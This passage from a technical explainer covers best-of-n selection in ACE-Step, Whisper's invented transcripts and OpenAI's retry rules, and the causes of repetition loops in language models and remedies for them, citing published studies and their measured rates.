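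Further training makes ACE-Step's output better but less varied, according to its developers' ratings. They rate the standard base model, which has had only the main training, medium for quality and high for diversity. The version with additional training on selected songs gets high for quality and medium for diversity. Users can download either version, whereas Microsoft released VibeVoice only without post-training.

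### Choosing among several songs

ACE-Step 1.5 can generate up to eight songs at once and score them automatically. An optional function generates the next batch with new seeds while the user listens. Gong recommends narrowing the choice with the scores, then picking the final song by ear. This is best-of-n selection with a person making the final decision, so users can still hear the rejected songs, unlike in normal use of Tortoise.

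Scoring mainly saves listening time. The developers say that a song takes less than ten seconds to generate on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers, but listening to eight four-minute songs takes 32 minutes. Gong's favourite score measures how well the singing follows the lyrics. Gong, Song and colleagues describe one such measure, which uses the model's attention to check that the singing covers the lyrics and moves through them in order. They report a correlation above 95% with human judgements of timing. However, the measure doesn't detect dull melodies and can't be used on instrumentals.

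According to Gong, users of the hosted music services Suno, Udio, MiniMax and Mureka also enter a request, listen to a few versions and pick one. This is a competitor's account, and he doesn't say how many versions each service provides. The services could also discard some songs before users hear them, but offering a choice isn't evidence that they do.

Suno's version 5 scored higher than ACE-Step 1.5 for lyric alignment (34.2 against 26.3) and style alignment (46.8 against 39.1). A better model would explain this gap, even if Suno doesn't generate several songs and deliver only the best. ACE-Step also has a free hosted version, which its developers advertise as "faster & more stable" than running the model at home. They don't say whether "stable" refers to the songs or to the software. Even if the hosted version ranks several songs before delivering one, people who run the open model can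 do the same with the scoring tools that come with it.

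## Whisper and the sentences it invents

Transcription models can also add content that isn't in the input. Whisper, which OpenAI released as open weights in 2022, is still the most popular open transcription model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for its large-v3 version, roughly eight times as many as the next most downloaded open model. Whisper transcribes clear speech accurately, but over silence or noise it often writes a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. OpenAI's free code for running Whisper tests each piece of the transcript and tries again if a test fails, so people who run the model at home may benefit from these retries without knowing it.

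### Why silence produces text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a model trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. The software cuts a recording into 30-second segments. An encoder converts each segment into numbers that represent its sound, and a decoder writes the transcript token by token. Each token's probability depends on both the audio and the text so far, so the decoder is a language model that also takes audio into account.

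When the audio is silence or noise rather than clear speech, it doesn't favour any one transcript, so Whisper's output depends mostly on which sentences are common in its training data. For example, "Thank you for watching" might be 200 times as common in that data as "The parcel arrived on Monday". If someone clearly says the parcel sentence, the audio might fit it a million times better, which makes it 5,000 times as likely overall. The hum of a fridge fits both sentences equally badly, so "Thank you for watching" remains 200 times as likely. Whisper doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training it to predict transcripts pushes it towards the same answer.

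Early versions of Whisper tended to insert speakers' names that were almost always wrong, because many transcripts in the training data include names that the audio rarely reveals. Brief further training on transcripts without names stopped this. The invented thanks to viewers probably come from subtitles of online videos in the same way, though OpenAI hasn't published the training data.

Whisper has a special token for segments without speech, and its training included some of these segments. But Radford and colleagues found that the token's probability alone did not reliably identify silence.

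### Mishearing and invention

In one recording used in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a person says "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter", then continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter". Writing "take" for "pick" is a mishearing, because Whisper got a spoken word wrong. The second sentence matches no sound in the recording, so it is a speech hallucination. Readers can often correct a mishearing such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", but without the recording they have no reason to doubt an invented instruction.

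Word error rate counts misheard and invented words in the same way. If two systems each transcribe 1,000 recordings of ten words, one might get 500 words wrong, while the other gets 400 wrong and adds an invented ten-word sentence to ten of the transcripts. Both have a word error rate of 5%, but the second invents a sentence in 1% of its transcripts. The measure is also undefined for recordings without speech, where Whisper is least reliable, because the correct transcript has no words to divide by.

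Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, found this problem in practice. To provoke hallucinations, they trained several recognisers on data in which some recordings had the wrong transcripts. One of these models had a word error rate of 6.99% on clean speech, slightly better than the 7.27% of a model trained on correct transcripts.

A few long loops can have the opposite effect and dominate the average. Zolkepli measured a word error rate of 60.7% on Malaysian speech for a version of Whisper adapted to Malay. Excluding the roughly 1% of clips with loops lowered it to 33.9%.

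### The retry rule in OpenAI's code

Radford and colleagues describe a procedure for long recordings, which the code applies to each segment:

1. Decode the segment at temperature 0, which means looking for the most probable text.
2. Compress the text with gzip, a common file-compression program, and divide the original size by the compressed size. A ratio above 2.4 fails the test, because repetitive text compresses well.
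3. Average the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. An average below −1 fails the test, because it means that the model gave its own choices low probabilities.
4. If the text failed either test, decode again at temperature 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0, until a version passes.

The average in the third step is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. A sample transcript about a day at the beach in OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the reference page for its hosted service, has a compression ratio of 1.24 and an average of −0.29, or a typical probability of 75%. It passes both tests on the first attempt. A sentence repeated twenty times would fail the compression test easily, since it compresses to little more than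 one copy.

Higher temperatures add randomness, which can break a loop. However, the code may try all six temperatures without finding a version that passes, according to the documentation published by Mintlify, so retries don't guarantee a good transcript.

Under a separate rule, the software treats a segment as silent if the no-speech token has a probability above 0.6 and the average in the third step is below −1. These rules can interfere with each other. *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments*, a code change recorded by SemanticDiff, stopped the software from retrying segments that already looked silent. According to SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, it also stopped retries for segments that had failed only the compression test, even though a later step did not treat them as silent. Until the developers corrected the rule, repeated text over near-silent audio could apparently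 miss its retries and stay in the transcript.

The tests work best for loops and for text to which the model assigns a low probability. "Thank you for watching" is short, doesn't repeat itself and may have a high probability, so it can pass both. In the retry formula for Tortoise, the share of failures that the check catches would be high for loops and low for high-probability inventions.

Radford and colleagues measured the average word error rate on seven sets of long recordings as they added each step.

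| Step added | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 11.0% |
| Beam search | 10.6% |
| Retries at higher temperatures | 10.6% |
| Rule for silence | 10.2% |
| Earlier transcript as context | 10.0% |
| Limit on the first timestamp | 10.0% |

The published error rates with and without retries are identical to the last digit on all seven sets. Either the retries changed almost nothing or someone copied the wrong row. The paper claims that every step reduced the error rate, but these figures don't support that claim for retries, the best-known step. Retries might still remove rare loops that barely affect the average.

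Using the earlier transcript as context helped on average but raised the error rate on one set from 4.61% to 6.16%. The context helps with unclear words, but it can carry an invented sentence into the next segment. Cloudflare, which hosts Whisper, suggests that switching off this context may prevent hallucination loops.

### The same weights in other software

Other software can run the same weights without these rules. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, has no settings for the compression, probability or silence thresholds. A company that moves Whisper from OpenAI's code to vLLM could see more loops and invented text with the same weights. Cloudflare lets users adjust the thresholds, and its defaults are OpenAI's values of 2.4 for compression and 0.6 for silence.

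OpenAI also sells access to Whisper as a hosted service called whisper-1, which it says runs the open version 2 model. If a customer sets the temperature to 0, the service automatically retries at higher temperatures until the text meets certain thresholds. This is a documented case of a hosted service replacing a failed output before the user sees it, though Whisper's free code does the same. Users can still detect the retry in whisper-1's most detailed response format, which gives the temperature used for each segment. If they requested 0 and a segment shows a higher value, the first attempt at that segment failed.

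The documentation for the hosted service isn't fully reliable. OpenAI tells customers to consider a segment silent if its no-speech probability is above 1.0, but a probability can't exceed 1. In the forum thread *Inconsistencies in the Temperature parameter in Transcriptions endpoint*, a user reports that omitting the temperature has a different effect from setting it to 0, although 0 is supposed to be the default.

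### What *Careless Whisper* measured

Koenecke and colleagues wanted to know how often Whisper invents text in ordinary use, and whether it does so more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that brain injuries can cause. They cut interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research archive, into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds and transcribed each segment twice, in April and May 2023. Where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the correct text, the researchers checked for hallucinations by hand.

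Koenecke and colleagues found hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Across the two runs, 312 transcripts, or about 1.2%, contained a hallucination. They judged 38% of the 312 to be harmful. In 19% the invented text described violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, in 13% it made up names, relationships or health problems, and in 8% it imitated a broadcaster or linked to a website. In one case, Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella.

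Whisper often hallucinated on the same segments in both runs, though the invented words usually changed. If 187 segments produced 312 hallucinated transcripts in two runs, 125 of them must have failed both times and 62 only once. A segment that failed in one run therefore failed in the other about 80% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the comparison missed any hallucination that was the same in both runs. If failures were independent and occurred at a rate of 1.2%, only about two segments would have failed twice. The failures therefore depended mostly on the audio, and transcribing a failed segment again would usually have produced another hallucination.

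Koenecke and colleagues were puzzled that the text varied even though they had left the temperature at its default of 0. They suggested that Whisper relies too much on language modelling. The retry rule is probably another cause, because when a segment fails the tests, the software decodes it again with random sampling.

Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Speakers with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their recorded time contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the others. Longer pauses were linked to more hallucinations, but the difference within each group was small. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with hallucinations were 42.4% voiceless on average, compared with 40.6% for the rest.

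#### Open weights or hosted service

Koenecke and colleagues almost certainly used OpenAI's hosted service rather than the open weights, though they never say so outright. They refer to the "default Whisper API" and say that they opted out of data storage for every API they tested, which would make no sense for a model on their own computer. But they also date the API to September 2022, when OpenAI released the open weights, and link to the open code when they discuss an update.

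The study also tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI on the 187 segments and found no comparable hallucinations. If Whisper was hosted too, the comparison is between hosted services and doesn't show whether open-weight models fail more often. It would also mean that a hosted service passed invented sentences to its users when it could have checked its output.

The comparison favours the rivals because Koenecke and colleagues chose the 187 segments because Whisper had failed on them. Another service could have failed on different segments without affecting the result. The rivals' clean record on these segments is still striking. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that the rivals use a different kind of model, but better training or checks on the output could also explain it.

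"Careless Whisper" reports that only 12 of the 187 segments that had produced hallucinations in the spring did so again in December 2023. Chance can't explain that drop, given how many had failed twice in the spring. The paper credits an update by OpenAI in late November. If whisper-1 was already running the version 2 weights in the spring, the improvement must have come from the software around the model. In a random sample of 250 segments, only one produced a new hallucination.

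### Rates on silence, music and noise

Conversations contain mostly speech, so a rate of about 1% is weak evidence of what Whisper does when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli tested five versions on 42 clips of room noise, 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds without voices. He used greedy decoding without retries, so the rates in the table are for single attempts. The last column gives the share of spoken phrases that each version transcribed.

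| Version | Words on room noise | Words on music | Words on other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

If a lone full stop also counts as output, all three OpenAI versions fail on every clip. Definitions like this are one reason published rates differ so much. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for large-v3 from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), which found that the rate also depends on the type and length of the sound.

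The choice of recordings matters even more. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips that made large-v3 loop or write words where a voice detector found no speech. He kept 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sound, but only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which includes YouTube audio already cut to the spoken parts. A developer who tests only on carefully prepared speech will underestimate the problem.

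Many of the sentences Whisper invents are stock phrases, so a filter can delete them. The 2025 investigation compiled a "Bag of Hallucinations" for this purpose, and Zolkepli merged it with other lists to make one of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. When large-v3 wrote text for clips without speech, 53.6% of its outputs matched a phrase exactly. But about a fifth of the outputs for clips with speech matched one too, and the text alone doesn't show whether somebody said "thank you for watching".

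### Teaching a model to write nothing

A developer can instead train Whisper on recordings of noise with an empty transcript as the correct answer. Mesolitica, which develops Malay language models, did this for its versions of Whisper. Its turbo version produced far less text over noise, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the model it adapted. Apparently it learned to write less in general rather than to recognise silence. Training on Malay may have contributed to the drop, since most of the test phrases were in other languages.

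Zolkepli addresses this by adding training recordings in which a synthetic voice says the commonly invented phrases, with those phrases as the correct transcript. The model then has to use the audio to decide whether to write them. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether the data included these recordings. Adding them reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and increased the share of spoken phrases transcribed in 32.

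The best model wrote words on one of the 42 room-noise clips (2.4%). On clips of real noise and other sounds, the rate fell from 99.9% to 47.8%, though the starting rate is so high mainly because Zolkepli chose clips that had caused large-v3 to fail. The share of spoken phrases recovered rose to 82.7%, but the test used synthetic speech like that in the training data. The remedy also raised the word error rate on clean English from 3.5% to 4.1% and the average character error rate across 58 languages from 30.5% to 39.8%.

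Whisper's hallucinations may also affect models trained on its transcripts. Developers often train smaller recognisers on these transcripts after filtering out the invented text. Zolkepli argues that the smaller models hallucinate too, because their training data has no examples of silence paired with an empty transcript. But he didn't test any of these smaller models, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that one of them, Distil-Whisper, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

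*Calm-Whisper* targets particular attention heads, which are units of the model's attention mechanism. It reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on audio without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjust the encoder's internal values while the model runs, without changing its weights. This cut large-v3's hallucination rate on audio without speech from 86.88% to 27.33%, but slightly increased errors on real speech. Customers of a hosted service can't make this adjustment themselves, just as they can't add the attention-based check for long speech recordings.

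### How the audio loses its influence

Aparin and colleagues also found that a simple linear rule applied to the encoder's values can help predict a hallucination, so the warning signs are present before the decoder writes anything. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in the encoder where the transcript comes to depend on the audio, a dependence they call grounding. They studied two NVIDIA Conformer recognisers rather than Whisper.

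They skipped one encoder block at a time and checked how the transcripts changed. Skipping a middle block made little difference, but skipping the last one increased the share of transcripts that diverged almost completely from the speech by 94 to 99 percentage points in one model and by 42 to 88 in the other.

However, another language model judged 354 outputs from the experiments and found no fluent inventions. The divergent transcripts from one recogniser, which like wav2vec2 doesn't use the text it has already produced, were mostly garbled fragments. Those from the other, which does, were mostly loops. Sayed and colleagues conclude that loss of grounding is necessary but not sufficient for a hallucination. In Whisper, the other requirement may be a decoder trained on enough text to write a plausible sentence without help from the audio, but their experiments don't test this.

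They also found that automatic counts can overstate hallucinations. In normal use, their rule for divergence flagged 301 transcripts from the two models, but only 9 were fluent inventions. Most of the others were ordinary recognition errors in short sentences.

### Newer transcription models

Newer models still produce text from noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's model, tested several recognisers on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model produced text for 4.5%, but its developers also put together the test set. Zolkepli reported much higher rates for Whisper, but on different recordings.

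OpenAI now hosts newer transcription models alongside whisper-1, including gpt-transcribe and gpt-4o-transcribe. Its reference page gives no hallucination rates for them. The page describes an optional setting that splits the audio based on voice detection before transcription. Unless a developer turns this on, the service transcribes the whole recording as a single block.

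## Language models caught in repetition loops

Language models can get stuck in repetition loops, where they repeat a phrase or a line of reasoning until something cuts them off, usually a length limit. Whisper sometimes does this too, so its free software tests transcripts for repetition. Loops became less severe as language models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a small open reasoning model looped in 76% of its attempts at competition mathematics under greedy decoding.

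### How a loop keeps going

Suppose a model has just written a sentence of ten tokens, and each copy already in the text makes the next one more likely. With invented numbers, the loop might develop like this:

| Copies so far | Probability of each token | Probability of another full copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 59.9% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 90.4% |
| 5 or more | 0.999 | 99.0% |

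The model reaches a sixth copy only about 2% of the time, because it has to pass every row of the table. When it does, it writes about 99 more copies on average before a different token breaks the pattern.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, multiply probabilities to calculate how long a loop will survive. They gave eleven open models up to 200 copies of the same text and measured how strongly each model favoured continuing the repetition. The preference rose steeply over the first few copies and then mostly kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the typical odds in favour of the next repeated token were about 400 to 1 for Llama-3.2-3B and more than 60 million to 1 for Gemma-2-9B.

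Decoding settings can remove the model's remaining chance of leaving a loop. In the parcel example, top-p sampling helped by removing a faulty second "on", but in a loop the repeated token is the probable one, so top-p sampling removes the alternatives. With a top-p of 0.9, any token with a probability of at least 0.9 becomes the only candidate. In the table, this happens from the second copy onwards, so the loop can't end before the length limit. Chen and Wang call this a lock. Depending on the model, a top-p of 0.9 kept 71 to 100% of their 150 test passages locked through the last ten copies, while sampling from all tokens locked none.

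A model can loop until it reaches the length limit even when it has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output such as JSON, tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the recommended settings, which include a temperature of 0.6, 59 of 360 attempts looped to the limit. At the same temperature but with no tokens excluded from sampling, 53 still did.

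*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) links this persistence to attention. The models in the study gave most weight to the first few tokens and to roughly the last 128. Once copies fill those recent tokens, almost everything the model attends to makes another copy more likely.

### Circling in different words

A program can easily find a sentence that repeats word for word, but it has more trouble detecting a model that keeps returning to the same idea in new words. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, saw this behavior when they asked Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, for lists of facts. The 31B model could spend thousands of tokens on the title of one television episode, doubting its answer, announcing a fresh start and doubting it again. Their detector looks for a short passage repeated at least three times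 at the end of the output, or for four consecutive list entries with the same content. Neither test catches a model that keeps circling without settling into fixed wording.

Language models often start repeating ideas before they repeat exact wording. Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by their internal representations and found that it was already cycling through the same few groups while its wording still varied. Many sentences in this phase began with words such as "But" or "Wait". The model had reached an impasse and kept retrying instead of stopping.

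In one example from Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. This cycle repeated several times and ended when the model made a different mistake.

Published loop rates depend on what counts as a loop. Pipis and colleagues require the same run of 30 words or word pieces to appear at least 20 times. By that standard, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its attempts with greedy decoding. The rate rose to 84% under a looser standard of ten words or word pieces appearing ten times. However, nearly all the additional cases that the team inspected were false alarms, such as a mathematical expression legitimately reused in the working.

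### Loop rates for the same models in two studies

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model made 20 attempts per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. Duan and colleagues used the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and their own LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including square roots to hundreds of digits, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. The table shows Duan and colleagues' results at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty of 1.1.

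| Model | AIME, greedy (Pipis) | AIME 2025, temperature 0.6 (Duan) | LoopBench, temperature 0.6 (Duan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 6.7% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 10.0% | 41.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 3.3% | 41.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 0% | 30.1% |

The AIME columns aren't strictly comparable, because the studies define loops differently and 3.3% is one problem out of 30. Still, the gaps are large enough to suggest that the same weights can be nearly free of loops on one task and fail in a third of cases on another. A developer who tested QwQ-32B only on contest mathematics would have little warning of the LoopBench result.

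Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping. This apparent disagreement shrinks when loops of digits are separated from loops of sentences. In Duan and colleagues' results, sentence loops fell from 10.4% for Qwen3-8B to 4.3% for Qwen3-32B, while digit loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. These trends nearly cancel in the totals, which were 29.3% and 30.7%. Sentence loops also fell with size in the DeepSeek models based on Qwen. Larger models may therefore be better at getting past an impasse in an argument but no better at ending a long run of repeated digits.

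Sentence loops mainly affect reasoning models. In Duan and colleagues' tests on LoopBench, no ordinary instruction-following model had a sentence-loop rate above 2.9%, compared with 44.9% for the worst reasoning model. Digit loops occurred in every kind of model.

### Why a model starts to loop

Developers often make a small reasoning model by distillation, training it on the written reasoning of a larger one. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of attempts with greedy decoding, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A small model that learned perfectly would loop as rarely as its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

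They describe one way such an error could produce a loop. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The student learns to restate facts easily but can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones, so it splits the 70% evenly among those five options, giving each 14%. Restating still has 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it, returns to the same point and chooses it again.

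The team trained a small model from scratch on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions. Under greedy decoding, it moved back and forth near the start and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The team also looked for the same pattern in OpenThinker3-1.5B. They stopped it just before a loop in one AIME problem, then had it and its teacher each continue from that point 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, another language model, identified a useful idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and only one of the student's. This fits the explanation, though it is only one problem.

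The rate of looping also varies with problem difficulty. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at hard problems and 13% at easy ones. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems, apparently because it often solved them and then kept repeating that it would now present the answer.

#### Training data or copying circuits

Learning errors explain how a model comes to repeat itself, but not why each repetition makes the next one more likely. One explanation is that the training text contains repetition, so the model learns that repeated text tends to keep repeating. Another involves copying circuits inside the trained model, especially induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and copy what followed. These circuits help the model reproduce a name correctly, but they may also cause loops by repeatedly copying the model's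 own output.

Experiments support the idea that training data contributes to repetition loops. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on datasets with different amounts of repetition, and more repetitive data led to more repetitive output. Pipis and colleagues got a similar result with their puzzle. When one training example in a thousand was a loop, the model's probability of continuing a loop climbed towards 1 as it repeated itself. Without these examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

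But models trained on the same data don't always behave the same way. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave each of 17 models 96 random pairs of tokens. At each step, the software took the most probable next token and used the latest two tokens as the new input, to see whether the sequence settled or kept wandering. For Pythia-160M, 43% of the starting pairs led to a token that kept predicting itself, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M. The two models are similar in size and general design, and both were trained on the same collection of text, The Pile.

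Sequences from the larger GPT-Neo models reached the newline character even more often than those from most Pythia models, but almost never got stuck there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training data influences where a sequence goes, while something in the weights determines whether it gets stuck.

The census compares finished models that differ in training schedule, tokenizer and much else, any of which could explain its results. It doesn't change how the models are trained, so it can't refute Li and colleagues' experiment. It also uses only two tokens of context and no prompt, and adding nine tokens can change how a model behaves in this test. The two explanations are compatible, since the data may determine which copying circuits form. It is still unclear how much each contributes when a current reasoning model loops after thousands of tokens.

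### Raising the temperature

Many developers recommend sampling at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. Pipis and colleagues cite the Hugging Face pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples. Chen and Wang used the recommended settings for Qwen3 (a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 20 candidate tokens) and Llama 3.1 (a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9). All these settings avoid greedy decoding, which had the highest loop rates in Pipis and colleagues' tests.

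The recommended settings reduce looping but don't eliminate it. With them, the five models that Chen and Wang tested on structured output still looped to the limit in 319 of 1,800 attempts, or 18%. Gemma 4 looped on lists of facts at a temperature of 0.7. When its smallest version was asked to name the 88 constellations with reasoning mode off, it looped with seven of eight seeds. At that rate, three independent attempts would all fail 67% of the time.

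Higher temperatures do not correct the learning error. In the path-finding puzzle, sampling at a temperature of 1 greatly reduced the loops, but the model still took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 models stopped looping at high temperatures but still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

Sampling more randomly can prevent loops but make answers less complete. When Chen and Wang sampled from all tokens at a temperature of 1, Llama-3.1-8B no longer repeated itself until it reached the output limit, but the share of its answers with at least 90% of the requested items fell from 52.8% to 23.1%.

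### Penalising repetition

A repetition penalty acts on the loop more directly. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of at least 1.15 reduced Gemma 4's loops in several cases, but 1.30 damaged the E4B model's code. When asked for a program in the programming language Rust, the model ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 samples, with increasingly broken syntax. It had used the command `writeln!` several times, so the penalty pushed it towards `writable!`, which doesn't exist. The penalty also garbled refusals, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 didn't damage the code, and neither did 1.30 in the larger 31B model, but the team tested only one Rust prompt.

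The repetition penalty in this test divides positive scores by a set value and multiplies negative scores by it, whereas OpenAI's version subtracts from the scores. The effect of dividing or multiplying depends on where zero falls among the model's scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a value of 1.3 then lowers a score of 12 by 2.8, when it would have lowered the original score of 2 by only 0.5. A setting that is mild for one model can therefore be severe for another.

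Chen and Wang also show that a penalty with a fixed maximum may never break a loop. If it can subtract at most 2 from a score, a top-p of 0.9 still rules out every alternative to a token whose probability had reached 0.985 before the penalty. A penalty that grows with every copy eventually breaks the loop, but software often limits how far back it counts. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, counts only the last 64 tokens by default. With this limit, a frequency penalty of 0.5 left most passages locked in ten of the eleven models, while counting over the whole text left none locked by the end.

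A more selective penalty called DRY, also common in home software, grows with the length of the passage that the next token would repeat. DRY restarts its count after a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting. JSON and lists are full of these characters, so the penalty stays small there. All 199 loops that persisted despite DRY in Chen and Wang's free-running tests had at most seven tokens between such characters. Chen and Wang therefore added a second penalty, which grows with how many times the same continuation has already appeared.

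| Settings | Outputs with a loop, of 1,800 | Loops that reached the limit | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points below recommended settings |
| DRY with count penalty | 34 | 0 | About the same as DRY |
| Count penalty alone | 92 | 1 | About the same as recommended settings |

DRY lowers accuracy in mathematical reasoning because mathematical working constantly reuses expressions. The count penalty alone looks better for reasoning, although it produces fewer new items in long lists than DRY. No penalty can distinguish repetition the user wants from repetition the user doesn't want. When Chen and Wang asked models to repeat a text word for word, DRY cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10%, with or without the count penalty.

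### Changing the cache or the weights

Other remedies need access to the model's internals. During generation, the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LoopGuard* that this cache helps sustain a loop, particularly when the software saves memory by keeping only the entries that receive the most attention, which in a loop are the repeated ones.

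LoopGuard monitors how varied the recent words are, how well the text compresses and how confident the model is. If the signs of a loop persist, it deletes the repetitive part of the cache. It keeps the start of the prompt, a thin sample of the earlier text and some recent tokens, and the model continues from there. Xu and colleagues report that this reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points. They used greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops, so the reduction in ordinary use would be much smaller. They also score loops partly by word variety and compression, which LoopGuard uses to detect them, and this may exaggerate the benefit.

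Lazaridis and colleagues instead changed the weights. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, reversing the effect of one neuron eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 outputs they used to choose the edit. On 96 new outputs, it reduced loops only from six to four, fixing five and causing three new ones. Across all four models, their best edits cut loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new outputs. But all of those loops came from reworded versions of the original prompts, and for the 26B model the edit did no better than random edits of the same size. With longer output limits, the remaining failures in the two larger models often turned into circling in different words, and removing a loop doesn't supply the fact the model failed to produce.

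Post-training can remove more loops than editing a model's weights. Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B using a method from the company Liquid AI that teaches the model to prefer other tokens where a loop begins. Looping outputs fell from 181 of 400 to none, compared with 104 for a weight edit. However, 113 of those 181 outputs still ran to the length limit without finishing. Longer training brought some loops back and damaged the model's other abilities, and the same method gave no overall improvement in one of the Gemma models.

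Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, applied a similar approach to models that read scanned documents, using looping outputs as examples of what to avoid. This cut loop rates by up to 87.6%, and their two finished models looped on 0.40% and 0.20% of the benchmark. The team works for the company that makes the models.

### Loops in hosted models

Someone who runs open weights can try any of these remedies, but customers of a hosted service can use only the settings that the provider offers. According to OpenRouter's notices, customers cannot change temperature, top-p or top-k for Claude 5 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4.7, so they cannot raise the temperature to break a loop. They also cannot choose greedy decoding, so loops may be less common if the provider fixes sensible settings.

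Duan and colleagues measured loop rates for hosted models on LoopBench, using each provider's default settings. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Hosted model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner and Chat | 12.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 15.1% | 16.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 16.1% | 16.7% |
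| MiMo-V2-Flash | 23.4% | 20.8% |

The open reasoning models in the study had looping rates of 15.4% to 62.0%. Hosted models generally looped less often, but the ranges overlap. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, at 22.4%, looped slightly less often than the hosted MiMo-V2-Flash with thinking. These hosted models are no longer the newest, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hosting, because the models also differ in size and training and the researchers chose the settings for the open ones.

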